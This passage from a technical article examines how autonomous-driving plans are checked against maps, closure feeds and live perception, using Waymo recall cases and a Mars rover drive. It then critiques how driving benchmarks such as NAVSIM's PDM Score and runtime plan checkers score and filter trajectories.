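The problem came back in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's freeway driving on 11 November. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the department acted after three vehicles entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and after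 a separate incident involving highway patrol cars. The order covered only California, despite that article's headline, but Waymo itself extended the pause to its other markets.

Waymo then filed another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles according to Rivers. The company said in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) that the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was still working on a remedy. Eleven incidents in 40 days show that the summer's changes did not solve the problem. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of closures that the cars handled correctly.

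Gates cause a similar problem on smaller roads, because a gate that was open during the survey may be shut at night. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles and mentions 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024. Waymo again attributes the collisions to how its system detected or responded to the barriers, and does not mention the map.

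### Water on the road

Some conditions, such as friction and flooding, change too fast for any stored map. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio during extreme weather. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

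A map check would have passed this plan, since the road was in the right place and open to traffic. Perception had detected the water, so better detection alone wouldn't have been enough. The system needed a rule that the car must stop if the water might be too deep.

Waymo's interim remedy, made on the day of the event, was to add weather-related restrictions and change its vehicles' maps to keep them away from places where fast roads are more likely to flood. A map can store which roads tend to flood, even though it can't store today's water level. If the operator closes such a road whenever heavy rain is likely, the car will sometimes avoid a dry road, but this false fail is much less serious than driving into deep water.

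### Checking the map itself

Software can find some map errors before any car uses the map by testing it against rules that every correct map must satisfy. For example, if lanelet B follows lanelet A, the boundary lines of B must start exactly where those of A end. If a drafting mistake leaves a 10-centimetre gap between the two lanelets, part of a car's footprint lies outside the drivable area as the car crosses the gap, so every plan to drive along that lane fails the check.

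Another useful rule is that every traffic light on the map must have a stop line. If the line is missing, a formula that forbids crossing it on red never applies, and the checker passes trajectories that run the light.

One such rule comes from Waymo's utility-pole recall. Waymo said its updates would bring the map up to the company's specifications near poles by including a hard road edge between each pole and the drivable surface. A program can check for that edge at every pole in the map, but not at poles the surveyors missed.

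Tests that check a map against a set of rules catch contradictions and omissions within the map. They cannot detect that a road has changed, because an outdated map can still satisfy every rule.

### Detecting changes on the road

A car can detect that a street has changed by comparing its sensor measurements with the map. If a kerb is 2 metres to the right on the map but the sensors measure 1.5 metres, then the map, the localisation or the measurement is wrong. A constant offset from everything on the map suggests a localisation error, while a mismatch at a single kerb suggests that the kerb has moved.

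Real changes are rare, so most alarms can be false even if the detector is good. Suppose one junction in 10,000 has changed since the last update, and the detector finds 95% of changes and raises a false alarm at 1% of unchanged junctions. Over 10,000 junctions, it will raise about 100 false alarms and find about one real change. If the operator waits for two cars to report the same junction, and their errors are independent, the expected number of false alarms falls to one, while the chance of finding the real change falls only to 90%.

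Waiting means that at least two cars have to drive through the changed junction with the old map. A checker can reduce the risk by treating a single alarm as "undecided" and requesting a slower plan, but cars will then slow down unnecessarily at about 1% of junctions.

Sharing reports is especially useful for temporary closures. If the seven vehicles in the Bay Area entered the same closure one after another, a report from the first could have kept the other six out. But the first vehicle would have had to recognise the closure, and Waymo gives failure to recognise construction zones as one of the causes.

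### Closure feeds

Road authorities know about planned roadworks in advance and can publish the times and places as data. If C(t) is the area that the feed lists as closed at time t, the checker can use

D(t) = D_map \ C(t)

in place of D_map. The road-compliance test then rejects a plan to enter the closed lane even if the cameras don't recognise a single cone.

A complete and accurate feed would have covered the six Phoenix events, because Waymo describes those construction zones as pre-planned. For the seven Bay Area entries, Waymo mentions active construction but does not say whether it had been announced. The summer remedy included "operational changes" to better identify pre-planned zones, which may or may not have involved such a feed. No feed would have listed the moving roadblock that highway patrol cars formed in November. According to Rivers, a Waymo vehicle briefly used the shoulder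 to try to pass it.

Small errors in a closure feed matter at freeway speed. If the feed rounds the start of a closure to the nearest tenth of a mile, the cones may begin up to 80 metres before the listed point. A car at 65 mph (29 metres per second) covers that distance in less than three seconds, so a four-second plan could pass the check and still enter the closure. If the crew starts earlier than listed, the check can also pass a plan that uses a closed lane, and if the crew starts late, the check rejects plans to use a lane that is still open.

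### Letting live perception overrule the map

Closures that nobody announced leave only the car's own sensors. A cautious rule is to drive only where both the map and the sensors show free road:

D(t) = D_map ∩ D_seen(t).

If the perception software can remove ground from the mapped drivable area but never add any, the trajectory check catches every closure and obstacle that the software recognises in time. A car at 29 metres per second, with a response time of half a second and braking of 4 m/s², needs about 120 metres to stop, so the software must recognise a closure at least that far before the first cone. At 10 metres per second, the distance is 17.5 metres.

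The rule fails when cones direct traffic across the hard shoulder or into a lane that normally carries oncoming traffic. It requires both the map and perception to show free road there, and the map doesn't, so the car stops in the roadworks. Letting perception add drivable ground solves this, but then the check can pass an unsafe trajectory if perception misreads a row of cones. Some planners accept this risk everywhere, because they replace the stored map with one that a network predicts from the cameras. A compromise is to let perception remove drivable ground by itself but require confirmation from a feed or a remote operator before adding any.

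Waymo's spring incidents show that recognising a closure isn't enough if something else on the freeway takes priority over it. But a closed lane can't be an absolute barrier, because entering an empty one may be the best way to avoid a swerving lorry. Engineers have to rank closures against other concerns, as they do with conflicting traffic rules.

A checker also needs a rule for how long an observation, such as an officer's hand signal or a cone behind a passing lorry, remains valid after the sensors lose sight of it. Waymo's other November recall followed a collision at an intersection where, according to Claims Journal, the car was following an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. If a checker drops an observation as soon as the view is blocked, it goes back to using the mapped signals and lanes.

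### A coarse map of Mars

A poor map can be good enough if people check the plan carefully and the machine can wait. On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres across Mars along routes planned by Claude, an AI model from Anthropic. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the model used orbital images and slope data to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints.

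Before sending the commands, engineers at JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates the rover, ran them on a virtual copy of it and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route.

The engineers also had pictures taken from the ground, which the model had not been given. These showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the rover's drivers divided the route there more finely than the model had. Checking the route against the orbital pictures again would not have made the ripples any clearer. JPL describes the route as made without the input of human route planners, but this correction means that people did influence the final version.

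The rover's AutoNav system can steer around obstacles between waypoints, though it cannot plan far ahead. The drive on 10 December took two and a half hours, averaging about 1.6 metres per minute. Two successful drives, reported by the organisations that carried them out, are weak evidence of how often such a route would fail. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, got stuck in a sand trap and never got out, even though people had planned its routes. But Mars has no roadworks or traffic, and a rover that is unsure of the ground ahead can usually stop and wait for instructions without getting in anyone's way.

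## How benchmarks score generated trajectories

JPL's engineers checked Perseverance's routes one at a time, but developers of learned planners for cars need to compare thousands of plans. They use benchmarks to do this. A benchmark is a fixed set of scenes and a program that scores the plan a network produces for each one.

### Distance from the human's path

An older way to score a plan is to measure how far it is from the path a human driver took in the same recording. The average displacement error is the mean distance between each planned position and the human's position at the same time, and a lower error is better. The calculation doesn't use a map, the vehicle's footprint or information about other road users.

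Suppose a car is waiting at a traffic light that has just turned green. The road ahead is clear, and there are 0.3 metres between the car's side and the kerb. The human driver accelerates at 2 m/s² and covers 16 metres in four seconds. Here are three possible plans:

| Plan | Distance covered | Average displacement error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gentle start: accelerate at 1.6 m/s² | 12.8 m | 1.3 m |
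| Stay put | 0 m | 6.4 m |
| Copy the human's speed but drift 0.4 m to the right | 16 m | under 0.4 m |

The plan in which the car drifts and ends up 10 centimetres over the kerb has the lowest error. The plan with the gentle start is safe, but its error is more than three times as large.

Displacement error also failed in practice. Many researchers used it on nuScenes, a dataset designed for tasks such as object detection, not planning. *NAVSIM* reports that about 75% of nuScenes scenes are simple straight driving, where continuing as before is a good guess. A small network called AD-MLP received only the car's own speed and recent motion. Without camera images, it could not respond to a pedestrian in its path, yet its displacement errors matched the best on the dataset.

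Two other problems made the published numbers unreliable. Most planners received a command such as "left" or "straight", which developers derived from the end of the human's path, so the input revealed part of the answer. Research groups also wrote their own scoring code, and small differences between versions made comparisons unfair.

A single recorded drive is a narrow standard even when the driver did well. Rao, Tang and colleagues (*Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, 2026) bent and stretched recorded drives into millions of alternatives and scored them with NAVSIM's software. They found suitable alternatives in 95,998 scenes, and in 55% of those scenes at least one scored higher than the human's drive.

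### From a recorded scene to a PDM Score

NAVSIM scores what would happen if the car followed the plan:

1. The benchmark takes one moment from a 120-hour collection of recorded driving.
2. The planner can use images from eight cameras, laser measurements and up to 1.5 seconds of history. It also receives the car's speed and acceleration and an instruction to go left, straight on or right. The instruction comes from the lane map, not from the human's path.
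3. The planner returns a four-second plan and gets no chance to revise it.
4. A tracking controller steers a simulated car along the plan, in steps of a tenth of a second. Other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the simulated car does.
5. The software calculates five subscores and combines them into the PDM Score.

| Subscore | What it tests | Possible values |
| --- | --- | --- |
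| No at-fault collision (NC) | The car causes no collision | 0 for hitting a road user, 0.5 for hitting a static object, otherwise 1 |
| Drivable area compliance (DAC) | The whole footprint stays on the mapped road | 0 or 1 |
| Ego progress (EP) | Distance gained, relative to the rule-based planner PDM-Closed | 0 to 1 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | At every step, the car would not soon hit anyone if it kept its speed and heading | 0 or 1 |
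| Comfort (C) | Acceleration and jerk stay within set limits | 0 or 1 |

The formula multiplies the first two and takes a weighted average of the rest:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

In the traffic-light scene, suppose PDM-Closed also covers 16 metres and all three plans pass the tests for collisions, time to collision and comfort. Their scores are:

- Gentle start: 1 × 1 × (5 × 0.8 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 11/12 ≈ 0.917
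- Stay put: 1 × 1 × (0 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 7/12 ≈ 0.583
- Drift over the kerb: 1 × 0 × (5 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0

The kerb plan has moved from first place to last. Because DAC is all or nothing, the plan scores 0, the same score it would get for driving across a park. A plan that hits a bollard can still score up to 0.5, so the formula penalises touching a kerb more than hitting a bollard.

The benchmark averages the scores over all scenes, which hides how often a planner fails. A planner that produced these three plans in three scenes would average 0.5, and so would a planner that hit a bollard in every scene but was otherwise perfect. Readers need the subscores to tell the two planners apart.

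The PDM Score omits some important rules. *NAVSIM* acknowledges that the score does not account for stop signs or traffic lights, and the formula also has no term for the speed limit. If the light in the example had been red, the three scores would have been the same.

### Choosing difficult scenes

Most driving is so easy that a program that kept its speed and heading (the constant-velocity baseline) scored 79% on the full set of recordings. The human drivers scored 91%. The small gap between these scores made it hard to distinguish good planners from bad ones.

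The NAVSIM team therefore removed every scene in which the baseline scored above 0.8. They also removed scenes in which the human driver scored below 0.8, partly because annotation errors, such as an oversized box around a parked car, can make a normal drive look like a crash. In the remaining scenes, the baseline scored 22% and the human drivers 95%.

The selection largely solved the problem with networks that receive no data about the car's surroundings. On navtest, the standard test set of about 12,000 scenes, a network that received only the car's motion and the instruction scored 65.6 out of 100, while the planners with cameras in the same comparison all scored above 83.

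However, removing scenes where the human driver scored low also guarantees the human drivers a nearly perfect safety record. A recorded drive that left the mapped road would score 0, and one that failed the time-to-collision test would score at most 0.583, so neither scene could stay in the set. The human drivers' 100% on these tests therefore does not show how safely people drive.

The same rule can remove scenes in which the human was right to be cautious. Suppose a driver covers only 8 metres after slowing for a child who might run into the road. PDM-Closed predicts that the child will keep standing there, so it covers 20 metres. The driver's progress is 0.4 and the total score is (2 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.75. This is below the threshold, so the benchmark would drop the scene, although it would be a useful test of a planner.

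### The extended score

NAVSIM v2, by Cao and colleagues, replaces the PDM Score with the extended PDM Score (EPDMS). It adds two penalties, one for driving against the traffic (DDC) and one for running a red light (TLC). It also adds lane keeping (LK) and extended comfort (EC), which tests whether successive plans agree with each other. History comfort (HC) replaces the old comfort test and takes account of the car's motion just before the plan. Leaving aside a filter for human violations, the formula is

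EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16.

The Intelligent Driver Model now controls how other vehicles react to the simulated car, so a car behind it can brake instead of repeating its recorded movement.

If the plans in the traffic-light scene pass all the new tests, the gentle start scores 15/16 ≈ 0.94 and the kerb plan still scores 0. The score for staying put rises from 0.58 to 11/16 ≈ 0.69, because progress is now worth 5 of 16 points instead of 5 of 12. Running a red light now reduces the score to 0, but the benchmark still doesn't test for speeding or ignoring a stop sign.

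### Excusing what the human also did

The filter in EPDMS ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same kind of violation in the same scene. Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics*, the documentation for a version of the score in open-source driving software, states that the plan's subscore becomes 1 if the human's subscore is 0 and otherwise stays the same. The filter does not apply to extended comfort.

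Suppose a lorry has broken down, and the human and the planner both pass it by driving in the oncoming lane. Each gets 0 for driving direction and 0 for lane keeping. The plan would score 0 without the filter. The filter changes the plan's two subscores to 1, so if progress is 0.9 and the plan passes everything else, it scores 15.5/16 ≈ 0.97.

Cao and colleagues give two reasons for the filter. Some manoeuvres are justified even though they break a rule, as in the example, and labels can be wrong. If the map puts the edge of the road half a metre too far in, a careful driver and every good planner will appear to leave the road, and the planner would be penalised for the map's error.

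The filter cannot distinguish these cases from ordinary bad driving. If the human ran a red light, every planner can run it too without penalty. The German motorway recordings showed that common driving habits can differ widely from the law, so the test may excuse bad habits that a network learned from human driving. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that human driving is not always a gold standard and that the filter could hide important failures.

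The rule also ignores how serious each violation is. If the human driver's wheel crosses the mapped edge of the road by 5 centimetres, a plan that drives along the pavement passes the drivable-area test. This should rarely happen on navtest, because the scene selection removed drives that left the mapped road. But the selection used the original PDM Score, so it did not check for red-light or driving-direction violations.

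The filter is a reasonable compromise for ranking planners, since it treats them all alike and removes many false alarms. But it is a poor basis for claiming that a planner obeys the law. An evaluator who makes that claim should also publish the unfiltered score and list the excused violations, so that people can check which were labelling errors.

### A fault in the filter's software

For several months, the filter in the official software failed to correct two intermediate results, the weighted subscores and the product of the penalties. Gitpedia's copy of the NAVSIM changelog dates the fix to 29 September 2025. Before then, a violation could disappear from the subscores and still lower the final score. In the example of the broken-down lorry, the subscore for driving direction would have been perfect, but the total would have been 0.

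Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SparseDriveV2*, scored two planners on navtest with both versions of the software:

| Planner | Before the correction | After the correction | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SparseDriveV2 | 86.7 | 90.1 | +3.4 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 85.5 | 87.5 | +2.0 |

The plans were the same each time, but the correction widened the gap between the planners from 1.2 points to 2.6. Adding a fixed amount to an old score therefore can't correct it. The plans must be scored again, which requires the planner or its saved output. Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026) left one large planner out of the main comparison in *Driving on Registers* because they had no corrected score for it.

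Kirby and colleagues also found errors in the code for HUGSIM, a simulator that shows planners photorealistic street scenes. The comfort test used inconsistent acceleration limits, and the software calculated the heading wrongly before passing it to the controller. They corrected both errors and recalculated every score in their comparison. These cases show that a benchmark's scoring program needs testing as much as the planners do.

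### The best current scores

Rao and colleagues' planner, DriveSTA, has the highest PDM Score on navtest in their comparison, at 95.6 in its larger version. The larger version of *FPD-Drive* is just behind. The table compares them with older planners and with the human drivers, all out of 100:

| | No collision | On the road | Time to collision | Comfort | Progress | PDM Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
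| DriveSTA-Scale (2026) | 99.3 | 99.1 | 97.4 | 100 | 93.4 | 95.6 |
| FPD-Drive-Pro (2026) | 99.3 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 100 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Human drivers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| PDM-Closed | 94.6 | 99.8 | 89.9 | 86.9 | 99.9 | 89.1 |
| TransFuser (camera and laser) | 97.7 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 100 | 79.2 | 84.0 |
| Network without sensors | 93.0 | 77.3 | 83.6 | 100 | 62.8 | 65.6 |
| Constant velocity | 68.0 | 57.8 | 50.0 | 100 | 19.4 | 20.6 |

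Learned planners have improved a great deal since 2024, when TransFuser's plans left the road in about 7% of scenes. DriveSTA's plans leave it in 0.9%, or roughly 110 of the 12,146 scenes.

DriveSTA outscores the human drivers only because it makes more progress. If its progress score were 87.5, like theirs, its total would fall by about 2.5 points, to roughly 93. It scores lower than they do on collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, although the scene selection guaranteed their near-perfect results on those tests.

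The 0.1-point lead over FPD-Drive-Pro means little. When the NAVSIM team trained TransFuser three times with different random starting values, its score ranged from 83.3 to 84.4. Rao and colleagues trained each version of DriveSTA once and reported its best result on the test scenes, which tends to make a score slightly higher than it would be on new scenes.

Planners now train directly on the benchmark's tests. Kirby and colleagues' planner generates 64 candidate plans, and a second part of the network predicts each one's subscores from the camera images. NAVSIM's software supplies the correct subscores during training. On the road, the planner would choose the candidate with the highest predicted total.

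DriveSTA works similarly, and its results show that this design can fail when choosing among candidate plans. One version averaged 95.1, but the best of its 64 candidates in each scene would have averaged 99.8, so a nearly perfect plan was almost always available. In 1.65% of scenes, the network chose a plan that scored 0. NAVSIM's software can identify the best candidate because it has the map and the recorded movements of other road users, which the planner has to infer from its sensor data so far.

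Some of the extra progress comes from training on driving that is faster than the human's. Where the data allow it, Rao and colleagues speed up the human's drive by 25%, compressing five seconds into four. Kirby and colleagues found that a similar technique raised the PDM Score from 90.0 to 90.6 on their validation scenes. On seven scenes from NAVSIM v2, the technique lowered the EPDMS from 39.4 to 37.8, which they attribute to those scenes requiring more caution. Neither score checks compliance with the speed limit, so a gain in progress could come partly from speeding.

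EPDMS results need more care because researchers report them on two very different test sets. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *WA-JEPA*, report 91.7 on navtest. FPD-Drive-Pro scores 58.1 on navhard, the official set for NAVSIM v2, which adds a second stage that starts from artificial camera views away from the human's path. The subscores are:

| Subscore | WA-JEPA, navtest | FPD-Drive-Pro, navhard, recorded views | FPD-Drive-Pro, navhard, artificial views |
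| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No collision | 99.4 | 99.8 | 95.4 |
| On the road | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.8 |
| Driving direction | 99.7 | 99.9 | 95.1 |
| Traffic lights | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.3 |
| Progress | 87.8 | 77.0 | 80.5 |
| Time to collision | 98.9 | 99.3 | 93.5 |
| Lane keeping | 98.3 | 96.2 | 59.0 |
| History comfort | 98.3 | 97.3 | 96.8 |

Navhard multiplies the scores of its two stages, which is one reason its totals are so low. Most of the failures occur in the artificial views, where lane keeping drops to 59.0. In March 2026, the best planner in Cao and colleagues' comparison was still the rule-based PDM-Closed, at 56.6, which had exact positions and a map, while its rivals had only sensor data. FPD-Drive-Pro has since overtaken it. Cao and colleagues discourage researchers from reporting EPDMS on navtest as a "NAVSIM v2" result, since scores can be much higher there than on navhard (91.7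 versus 58.1).

### Scoring arms and mobile robots

Robot planners have no dominant score like NAVSIM's. Researchers commonly report the success rate, the collision rate and the number of plans that exceed a joint's limits on angle, speed or torque. These figures depend on what the researchers count. Suppose planner A returns a plan for all 100 tasks and 10 of the plans collide, while planner B returns only 60 plans and 3 collide. B has the lower collision rate, 5% of its plans against A's 10%, but it solves only 57 tasks while A solves 90.

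The success rate also depends on who decides what counts as success. Xie and Alanwar's two-armed planner reported success even when its path went through the shelves. In Zheng and colleagues' floor-plan tasks, counting only certified motions cuts the success rate of the best outside planner from 86% to 9%.

Some robot tests add up points instead of multiplying penalties. A post on the Open Robotics forum, *Trajectory efficiency always scores 6, Total end-effector path length*, includes the score sheet for an arm that had to push a plug into a port:

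| Item | Result | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contact | Gripper touched the mount for a network card | −24.0 |
| Duration | 45.73 seconds | +3.1 |
| Insertion force | Not excessive | 0 |
| Path length | 0.00 metres | +6.0 |
| Smoothness | Average jerk of 8.54 m/s³ | +5.0 |
| Task | Plug not inserted | +24.5 |

The arm hit the equipment and failed its task, but these items still add up to 14.6 points. Under a formula like the PDM Score, a penalty of 0 for the contact would have made the total 0. Adding points gives developers more information about a partial failure, but it also lets smooth, quick movement compensate for a collision.

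The path length on the sheet must be wrong, because a gripper that stays still has no jerk. According to the post's title, the efficiency score is always 6 points, so a direct movement and a long detour score the same on it.

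## Checkers that run alongside a learned planner

A benchmark scores a plan after the recorded drive is over. If the same tests ran in the car, software could reject a bad plan before the car followed it, or pick the best of several. But NAVSIM scores a plan using the exact map and the recorded movements of other road users, while a car has only its sensors, perhaps a stored map, and a forecast of how others will move.

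Suppose a car plans to cross a junction while a cyclist 15 metres to the side rides towards its path at 5 metres per second. The benchmark and a checker in the car apply the same rule to the plan, but the benchmark uses the cyclist's recorded motion and the checker assumes constant velocity. In the recording, the cyclist brakes and stops, so the benchmark passes the plan. The checker predicts that the cyclist will be in the car's path after three seconds, so it fails the plan. If the cyclist had been waiting at the kerb and then set off, the checker would have passed a plan that the benchmark fails.

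A checker that can veto the planned trajectory needs a backup to replace it, such as a fail-safe trajectory. Software that only chooses among candidate trajectories always returns one of them, even if they all fail the check.

### A predicted map and a fixed rule

In *DriveReferee*, Yu, Parikh and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict the map, then use ordinary geometry to check for collisions and road departures. They point out that the rules for detecting both are already known, and that a car lacks only the map needed to apply them.

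One learned planner generates a short video of the road ahead together with a trajectory. A separate network uses five frames from a single front camera to predict the drivable area and nine maps of the ground that vehicles occupy, one for the present and one for each half-second of the plan. The checker then simulates the drive with NAVSIM's tracking controller and bicycle model. At each simulated pose, it looks up the car's four corners and centre in a grid of 40-centimetre cells. A pose fails if any of these points is outside the drivable area or in an occupied cell. The checker also records the smallest clearance. It takes about 30 milliseconds per plan.

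If the first plan has a failing pose, or a clearance of 40 centimetres or less, the planner generates a second. DriveReferee switches to the second plan only if it has fewer failing poses, or the same number and at least 40 centimetres more clearance. If both plans leave the road, the car still follows one of them, so DriveReferee can choose between the plans but cannot reject both.

Five points also represent the car's footprint poorly. A motorcycle 0.8 metres wide and directly ahead would fit between the front corners of a car 1.8 metres wide. The check would first fail when the car's centre reached the motorcycle, by which time the front bumper would be more than 2 metres past the point of impact.

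### What a recall of 0.631 means

Yu and colleagues first gave the checker the true map and compared its decisions with those of NAVSIM's official evaluator. They used 1,060 scenes in which the planner's score was 0, with five plans for each. The planner's published subscores imply at most about 350 such scenes, so they may have used a different version of the planner. The checker agreed with the evaluator on 91.0% of decisions. A program that always answered "safe" would have agreed on 73.5%.

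| Test | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drivable area | 0.995 | 0.631 |
| Collision | 0.931 | 0.792 |

Precision is the share of failed plans that break the rule. Recall is the share of rule-breaking plans that the check fails. Of 1,000 plans that leave the road, this check would fail 631 and pass 369. A sound check has a recall of 1 as long as its assumptions hold. The map was correct here, so the misses come from the grid and the five points, not from the camera.

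On the standard test set, 2.2% of the original planner's plans left the road, or about 268 of 12,146. If the recall is the same for those plans, the check would fail 169 and pass 99. About 0.8% of the plans that pass would then leave the road, compared with 2.2% of all plans. That reduction is worthwhile, but a pass would not guarantee that a plan stays on the road.

A fail is much more reliable than a pass, since only one fail in 200 is a false alarm. This is nearly the reverse of a sound check, where a pass is reliable and a fail may only mean "undecided". Testing the whole footprint, enlarged by the 57-centimetre diagonal of a grid cell, would remove these misses but would also fail many good plans in narrow streets.

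### Half a metre of error in the map

In the car, the checker has to use the predicted map. Yu and colleagues ran the checker on the first plan for every test scene, once with each map. The clearance to the edge of the road differed by 0.50 metres on average, which is more than the car's margin in the first street example.

Comparing two plans on the same map cancels some of this error. Suppose plan A really has 0.1 metres of clearance and plan B has 0.6, but the map puts the kerb 0.5 metres too far out. The checker measures 0.6 and 1.1 metres, so it still ranks B higher. However, plan A's measured clearance is above the 0.4-metre limit, so plan A does not trigger the alarm and the planner never generates plan B.

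With the original planner, choosing between plans fixed 53 failing scenes and caused 9 passing ones to fail, as scored by the official evaluator. That is a net gain of 44 scenes out of 12,146, and most of the planner's failures remained. Having only one alternative plan to choose from probably also limited the gain.

The rule was more useful for training the planner than for choosing between plans in the car. The team ran the checker on true maps to build 462 pairs of plans, each with a passing plan and a failing one that resembled the human's drive, and trained the planner to prefer the passing plan. This raised the EPDMS by 0.92 points, compared with 0.30 for choosing between plans in the car. After this training, choosing between plans brought no measurable gain. Even with the true map, it added only 0.08 points.

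### Networks that learn the verdict

Many developers train a network to judge plans directly from camera images. *DriveVer* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a small one with 34 million parameters that takes 80 milliseconds per plan. The network receives the images, the car's motion, the navigation command and a plan. One output estimates whether the plan needs correcting, and another gives the direction to shift it.

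The training data come from 14,000 NAVSIM scenes with 16 candidate plans each. A plan counts as needing correction if its PDM Score is below 94.8, the human average. The correct direction to shift it is towards the human's path. In the car, the software shifts any plan that the network flags with enough confidence, then sends it to the controller without checking it again.

He and colleagues added DriveVer to four planners and raised the PDM Score of each. The subscores changed as follows, in points out of 100:

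| Planner | No collision | On the road | Time to collision | Progress | PDM Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiffusionDrive | +0.1 | +0.6 | −0.5 | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| AdaThinkDrive | −0.2 | 0 | −0.7 | +2.9 | +0.6 |
| ELF-VLA | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.3 | +1.9 | +0.5 |
| DrivoR | 0 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

With DriveVer, progress rose and time to collision fell for all four planners. For ELF-VLA, every safety subscore got slightly worse while the total score improved. The DriveVer paper, by He and colleagues, presents it as a safety measure, but on these figures it mostly makes cars drive farther.

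A learned judge can also work while using little information about the road. *Greedy Decoding Hides Good Plans* (2026) trains one to choose among plans sampled from a vision-language model, and finds that the car's own motion and the shape of the plan contribute most to the choice. Those two inputs can be enough to pick a plan that moves off at a green light over one that stays put, but they are a poor basis for detecting a kerb.

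Yu and colleagues compared a fixed rule with learned judges. Every method used the same planner, the same two candidate plans per scene and about the same number of extra samples. The fixed rule raised the EPDMS by 0.30 points, and the best two learned judges, which were similar to designs such as DriveVer, raised it by 0.23 and 0.26. Picking a plan at random, or picking the smoother or more cautious one, gained almost nothing.

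A learned judge that works from images has to infer the scene as well as judge the plan, so the team also trained one that received the same predicted map as the fixed rule, using 66,385 labelled plans. The difference between the two was −0.01 points (95% confidence interval −0.15 to +0.14), and they chose the same plan in 83.4% of scenes. In a related test, the learned judge gained 0.07 points with a tenth of the labels, while the fixed rule, which used no labels, gained 0.35.

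The whole effect was only about 0.3 points, so the interval is consistent with a modest advantage either way. The learned judge could have done better by learning to compensate for typical errors in the predicted maps, but there was no sign that it did. When results are this close, the computed verdict is preferable because an engineer can check the map after a mistake to see whether the kerb was in the wrong place, and can update the rule for a wider car by changing one number.

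### One checker for two planners

Mosaic, by Le Large and colleagues, applies the same collision check to proposals from both of its planners, PDM-Closed and the learned FlowDrive\*. The check rejects a plan if the car would cause a collision within two seconds, using the same constant-velocity forecast as PDM-Closed. It ignores the edge of the road, which a separate scoring step accounts for by multiplying a plan's score by the share of its poses on the drivable area. A plan with one pose in ten off the drivable area therefore loses a tenth of its score but can still be chosen.

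If both proposals fail, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s². Unlike a fail-safe trajectory, this manoeuvre is not checked in advance, and it needs slightly more grip than the dry road in the earlier examples provides. A car travelling at speed v that detects a stationary obstacle two seconds ahead has a distance of 2v in which to stop. Ignoring the response time, braking at a deceleration b takes a distance of v²/(2b), so the car can stop in time only if v is at most 4b. That limit is 32 m/s with braking of 8 m/s², but under 20 m/s on a wet road that allows 4.9 m/s².

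Le Large and colleagues tested Mosaic in closed loop on 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, with other vehicles reacting to the car:

| Configuration | At-fault collisions | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PDM-Closed with its original check | 25 | 92.18 |
| FlowDrive\* with its original check | 25 | 92.96 |
| PDM-Closed with the shared check | 17 | 92.37 |
| FlowDrive\* with the shared check | 15 | 93.37 |
| Both planners, no check | 40 | 92.82 |
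| Both planners with the shared check | 16 | 94.18 |

The shared check prevented collisions, and adding a second planner improved the score. The original checks worked only below 5 metres per second and braked half as hard, so the test doesn't separate the benefit of checking at every speed from that of braking harder. Emergency stops occurred in 0.12% of time steps.

The team inspected the 16 remaining collisions and attributed ten to unavoidable faults in the scenarios, such as a car that starts in a collision or an object that appears from nowhere, and two to wrongly assigned blame. The other four came from the constant-velocity forecast and noisy perception. The results depend on nuPlan supplying the map and the positions of nearby objects, which a car would have to determine itself.

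### A score with a pass mark

*AutoAgent0* (2026) adds a checker, a separate object detector and a set of recovery manoeuvres to an existing learned planner. The checker adapts the PDM Score and passes a plan that reaches 0.43:

score = NC × DAC × P × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·LK) / 12.

P is 0 if the time-to-collision test fails because of a pedestrian, and 1 otherwise. A plan that fails the test because of a vehicle loses only 5 of the 12 points, so if it passes everything else, it scores 0.58 and goes ahead.

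In the main configuration, the drivable-area test checks only the last position of the plan. It returns 1 for a driving or parking lane, 0.5 for the shoulder and 0 for anywhere else. If a car turning right cuts the corner, drives over the pavement for a second and is back in its lane by the end of the plan, the test still returns 1. Replanning twenty times a second doesn't help, because each new plan is also tested only at its last position, which can be on the road while the car is on the pavement.

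The checker rejects pulling over onto the shoulder, although the rule gives the shoulder a half mark and does not say so explicitly. The lane-keeping term LK is 0 if the endpoint is more than 1.5 metres from the centre of a lane, and the shoulder is always that far away when the lane beside it is wider than 3 metres. A plan that ends there scores at most 0.5 × 10/12 ≈ 0.42, just below the pass mark.

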